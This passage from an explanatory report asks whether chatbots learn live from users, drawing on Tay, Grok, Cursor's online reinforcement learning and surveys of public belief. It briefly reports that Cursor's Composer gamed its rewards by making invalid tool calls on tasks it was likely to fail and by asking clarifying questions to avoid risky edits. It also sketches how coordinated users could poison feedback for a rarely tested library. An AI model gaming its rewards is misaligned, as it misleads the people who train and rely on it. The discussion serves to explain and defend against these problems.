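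xAI's account probably leaves something out. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which earlier posts in a thread explain less well. Over the 4 July weekend xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions to encourage "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted, and she thought Grok's training had likely played a part. Musk seemed to agree about the training. In a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model that receives the instructions. The likeliest explanation is that the old instructions brought out material that Grok's training had already made available. That training took place before the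 update, so this would not be live learning either.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compared the episode with Tay and quoted an expert who considered such problems chronic in chatbots that use machine learning. This is partly right, but the repair depends on the cause. xAI could remove the bad instructions and publish the new ones. If users' posts had corrupted Grok's weights, changing the instructions might have hidden the damage without removing it.

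### Products that do update within hours

Cursor's engineers have described updating a model's weights several times a day based on what users do. They did this first with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, last updated in October 2025, called Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning (training on feedback from a product while people use it) to improve a service.

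Tab received more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could see whether programmers accepted each suggestion. Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

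Feedback on the old version becomes less useful once training has changed the model, so Cursor needs to release the new version quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 (the date given by Daily Dose of Data Science), Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Their software collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, and then adjusts the model's weights. It tests the new model before release. In a comparison on real users,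 Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

This is live learning, but it is very different from the popular picture of Tay. If the woman with the mistaken belief about her library mentioned it to Composer, Cursor would combine her response to Composer's work with a great many others and train on those, rather than simply storing her sentence for other users.

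Composer also learned some behaviors that Cursor had not intended. It learned to make invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of giving them a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers caught the second problem through monitoring, and they corrected the scoring in both cases.

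The same tests and monitoring offer some protection against data poisoning, and the large batches of data make it harder for one user to have much effect. But Jackson and colleagues discuss a model that exploits its rewards, not users who set out to sabotage it. A coordinated group could try to distort the rewards by keeping bad code and complaining about good code. If this made Composer worse at programming in general, the tests should catch the problem before release. An attack on Composer's code for one rarely used library would be harder to detect and outweigh, because the tests might not cover that library and few other users would be giving feedback on it.

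Other companies besides Cursor may well be doing this. Cursor's two systems show that updating a widely used model within hours is practical, at least in programming, where users quickly show whether a suggestion was good. Feedback is much less reliable in open conversation, as OpenAI discovered when people rewarded GPT-4o for agreeing with them.

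## Whether Tay created the belief that chatbots learn live

The claim about Tay's legacy is that Tay led many people to think ChatGPT and similar systems learn immediately from every conversation. A survey could fairly easily establish how common this belief is. Showing that Tay caused it is much harder, because Tay is only one of many things that could have given people the idea.

### What people believe about their chats

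*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "LLMs learn from my chats and remember me" as a common mistake about the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, along with the opposite mistake, that they remember nothing. Lin, a psychologist, thinks people who hold either belief are confusing the model's weights, the context of the current chat and the information that a product stores outside the model. He did not survey anyone to find out how common the first belief is. His wording also covers several beliefs. Someone who says that a chatbot learns from their chats may mean a memory feature or later training, and for many accounts they would be right.

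The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses their data. Asked what AI does when it responds to a prompt, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

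None of these answers mentions users' own chats, so the poll doesn't measure how many people believe chatbots learn live. But anyone who pictures a chatbot using a database could easily come to believe this, since a database can change as soon as somebody adds an entry.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on people's conversations by default. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result because it offers a rival chatbot that it advertises as private, and it did not weight the answers from its online panel. The other 47% presumably knew about this training, which happens after the conversation, but the results do not show how many of them thought it happened immediately.

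For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought the feature added their conversations to the model's general knowledge through something like continuous training. One asked whether it meant "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and putting it into the model. Others thought the chatbot forgot everything at the end of a chat, and several said they didn't know how memory worked. The researchers don't say how many people held each view. The interviewees who talked about training did not say how quickly they thought it happened.

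Few people reveal a belief that chatbots learn from conversations while they are chatting. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) searched 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python for requests that assumed something the chatbot could not do. Of the 450 it found, eight assumed that the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation. Another six were categorized as "continuous training", but those users had asked for something like the latest version of a piece of software, which assumes that the model is up to date, not that it learns from chats. The low numbers are weak evidence about belief, because a person can think a chatbot is learning from them and never write anything that shows it.

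Children may find it natural to think that chatbots learn live. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) asked schoolchildren how a chatbot made for their age group answered their questions. By far the most popular answer, picked by 24 children, was a "smart computer program that learns from questions and answers". The exact share is unclear because the counts for all the answers add up to 40, while the paper reports 32 selections from 31 questionnaires. The paper treats this answer as partly correct, and a child who chose it could have been thinking of training before the chatbot's release.

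The belief clearly exists, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample about live learning in particular. A good question would have to mention both how soon a chatbot could repeat what it was told and that it would be repeating it to someone else, such as "If you tell ChatGPT something false, could it repeat that to a stranger within the hour because you said it?"

### How writers told Tay's story

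Journalists linked Tay with live learning within a day of its launch. On 24 March, Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, introduced it to Fortune's readers as an "experiment in real-time machine learning". Further down, he attributed at least part of the trouble to Tay repeating users' statements, as an older chatbot called SmarterChild had done. He also recalled a Coca-Cola bot that reposted messages from fans until Gawker Media got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. A bot that only reposts messages doesn't need to learn anything, so the later part of the article, unlike its opening, gave readers some reason to doubt that Tay had learned anything.

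Snopes, a fact-checking site, wrote that Tay had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something. The site followed Microsoft's account and quoted the company's first statement. But Tay's tweets proved only that it had posted abuse, and learning was one of several possible explanations.

By 2019, the guess was being presented as fact. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) described the "repeat after me" command and said Tay had also "internalized some of the language" that trolls taught it. Its example was the reply about Ricky Gervais and atheism, which nobody outside Microsoft has traced to a troll. New America was more careful that year. It attributed Tay's Holocaust reply to associations Tay drew from its training material and from what it encountered later, though it also called the episode "a parable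 of machine learning gone wrong".

Tay has since become a teaching example. *AI & Trust*, a case study from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, presents a troll's tweet blaming Jews for the September 11 attacks, followed by a similar tweet that Tay "soon" posted. The order suggests that the first tweet caused the second. The case study does mention the repeat command, and it uses Tay to teach about trust, not about how ChatGPT learns. But the site's glossary describes AI as machines that can "think and learn like human beings". A student who read both could easily conclude that chatbots pick up opinions in conversation, as people do.

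Tay was an obvious comparison for later chatbot scandals, even when the causes were different. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, which is a problem with context. Sydney also used a web search to find a user's tweet about it and threatened him over the tweet, which could have looked like learning to anyone who didn't know about the search. Michigan Public compared Grok with Tay in July 2025, even though xAI blamed faulty instructions.

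### What people tweeted about Tay

Neff and Nagy studied the public's reaction to Tay by collecting 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on its actions and personality between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They found the tweets through hashtags such as #taytweets, read them for recurring themes and sorted them by wording and tone. They then compared their separate observations to catch anything either had missed.

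They describe two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that Twitter, millennials or humanity had ruined. One wrote that Tay "just held up a mirror" to what people find funny, and added that prejudice is learned. Others saw Tay as a threat and brought up science fiction, such as Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The victim theme is closer to a belief in live learning, because it assumes that users changed Tay. But calling Tay a mirror could equally mean that it reflected the public data Microsoft collected before the launch. Neff and Nagy don't say how many tweets belonged to each theme. They studied people who cared enough about Tay to tweet about it, had no earlier tweets about chatbots for comparison, and stopped collecting more than six years before ChatGPT came out. Their study is good evidence that some people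 talked as though users had corrupted Tay, but it can't show whether those people already thought chatbots worked that way or later thought the same about ChatGPT.

### Other possible sources of the belief

People could have got the idea from older chatbots. Cleverbot, a popular chatbot that the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put online years before Tay, answers people with things that earlier users typed.

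The word "learning" may be enough to create the belief, even without Tay. A person who learns something in one conversation can repeat it in the next. People who hear that ChatGPT uses machine learning may expect the same, without knowing that the learning normally takes place before release. The first-graders in *Ask Me Anything* were babies or not yet born when Microsoft withdrew Tay, but seven of them still chose the answer about learning from questions and answers.

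Other products may encourage the belief too. Video feeds such as TikTok's adapt to a viewer within a single sitting, so people may expect a chatbot to adapt just as fast. Memory features are a more direct source of the belief. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives an example in which a user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved this as a memory without being asked. The user could see that the product had learned something from the chat, but might not realize that the memory affected only their own account. The name of OpenAI's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", suggests an effect on other people but doesn't indicate how long it takes.

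Chatbots also make misleading statements about themselves. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) considers a model that tells a user "I have learned a lot from this conversation", although the underlying model does not learn in real time. A chatbot that promises to remember a user's correction can leave the same false impression, unless a memory feature saves the correction.

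In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), ordinary conversation was enough to make people think that a chatbot was learning. Sixteen of the 22 participants noticed a chatbot called Day adjusting to their feedback. The researchers then revealed the strategies they had assigned to Day, and much of what had looked like learning turned out to be a fixed pattern. Eleven participants looked back on these moments more critically, but 16 still credited Day with adapting to them. This is the best evidence for any of the rival explanations, though it covers what people thought Day learned from them, not whether they expected Day to pass anything on to strangers.

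### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, so researchers could test them against one another.

| Possible source | What researchers should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Tay | People who read that trolls taught Tay expect more live learning from ChatGPT than people who read only about the repeat command |
| Cleverbot and similar bots | Web posts from before March 2016 already make the claim about chatbots in general |
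| Everyday sense of "learning" | The belief is common among people who have never heard of Tay or used a chatbot |
| Recommendation feeds | Heavy users of these feeds hold the belief more often than others who use chatbots equally often |
| Memory features | The belief spreads after a company introduces memory, mainly among users who have it |
| Notices and chatbots' own promises | People who see such a message are more likely to hold the belief than people who use the same chatbot without it |

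Comparing the beliefs of people who remember Tay with those of people who don't could be misleading. People who remember Tay probably follow technology news and may know more than most about how language models work. Tay could therefore seem to prevent the belief that chatbots learn live, even if it had helped spread it. Randomly assigning people to read different accounts of Tay would avoid this problem. But this would show only whether the story can produce the belief now, so researchers would still need old posts or surveys to find out what happened after 2016.

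No published study seems to have tested Tay's influence in any of these ways. The nearest evidence, which is indirect, comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. Tay is not among the categories that at least 3% of people gave. This doesn't rule out an influence, since people can remember the lesson of a news story and forget the name.

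Timing is a bigger problem for the claim. Gottfried and colleagues also found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Many people therefore seem to have formed their ideas about chatbots long after Tay, often while using one. Zhang and colleagues interviewed people aged 19 to 27, who were children or teenagers in 2016, and mainland China blocks Twitter. None of the interviewees quoted on how memory works mentioned Tay.

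Tay may well have strengthened the belief among people who followed the news in 2016. There is no good evidence that Tay created it, and Cleverbot had already given people a sound reason to hold it.

### What the belief leads people to do

Some people try to teach chatbots. One user in the conversations studied by O'Brien and colleagues listed several pages of software documentation and told the chatbot to "read these links carefully and learn from them", although it could not open links. Three participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* later laughed at themselves for changing their own behavior in the hope of influencing the chatbot, Day. These people may not have thought that their teaching would affect the chatbot's conversations with anyone else.

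Teaching a chatbot works to some extent, but mostly for the person doing it. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) uses the example of someone who asks a chatbot to emphasize lifestyle more when discussing treatment for high cholesterol. The next user will not get that emphasis. The paper goes too far in saying that any such change disappears when the chat ends, because a memory feature may save it. But a doctor who corrected a chatbot to help other people's patients would mostly be wasting the effort.

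People can also wrongly believe that a chatbot forgets everything. Zhang and colleagues describe some users who start a new chat when the chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction. This clears the old conversation from the context, but the instruction may come back if the memory feature has saved it.

Other people worry that a secret will appear in a stranger's chat. One interviewee feared that the company was using data for training "from the very beginning", and some participants disguised what they typed or refused to use the memory feature. Many others are much less cautious. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors.

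ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will not learn a secret from one user's chat and repeat it to a stranger that afternoon. But if the company trains on the chat, a later model could repeat part of it. Lin notes that language models can reproduce pieces of their training data, especially standard phrases and famous passages. A model is much less likely to repeat a secret word for word if it appears only once in the data.

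Lin thinks many of the privacy risks come from what a company stores outside the model, such as logs and user profiles. People who worry only about the model repeating a secret may forget that the company still has the chat. Only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that courts and law enforcement can demand these chats.
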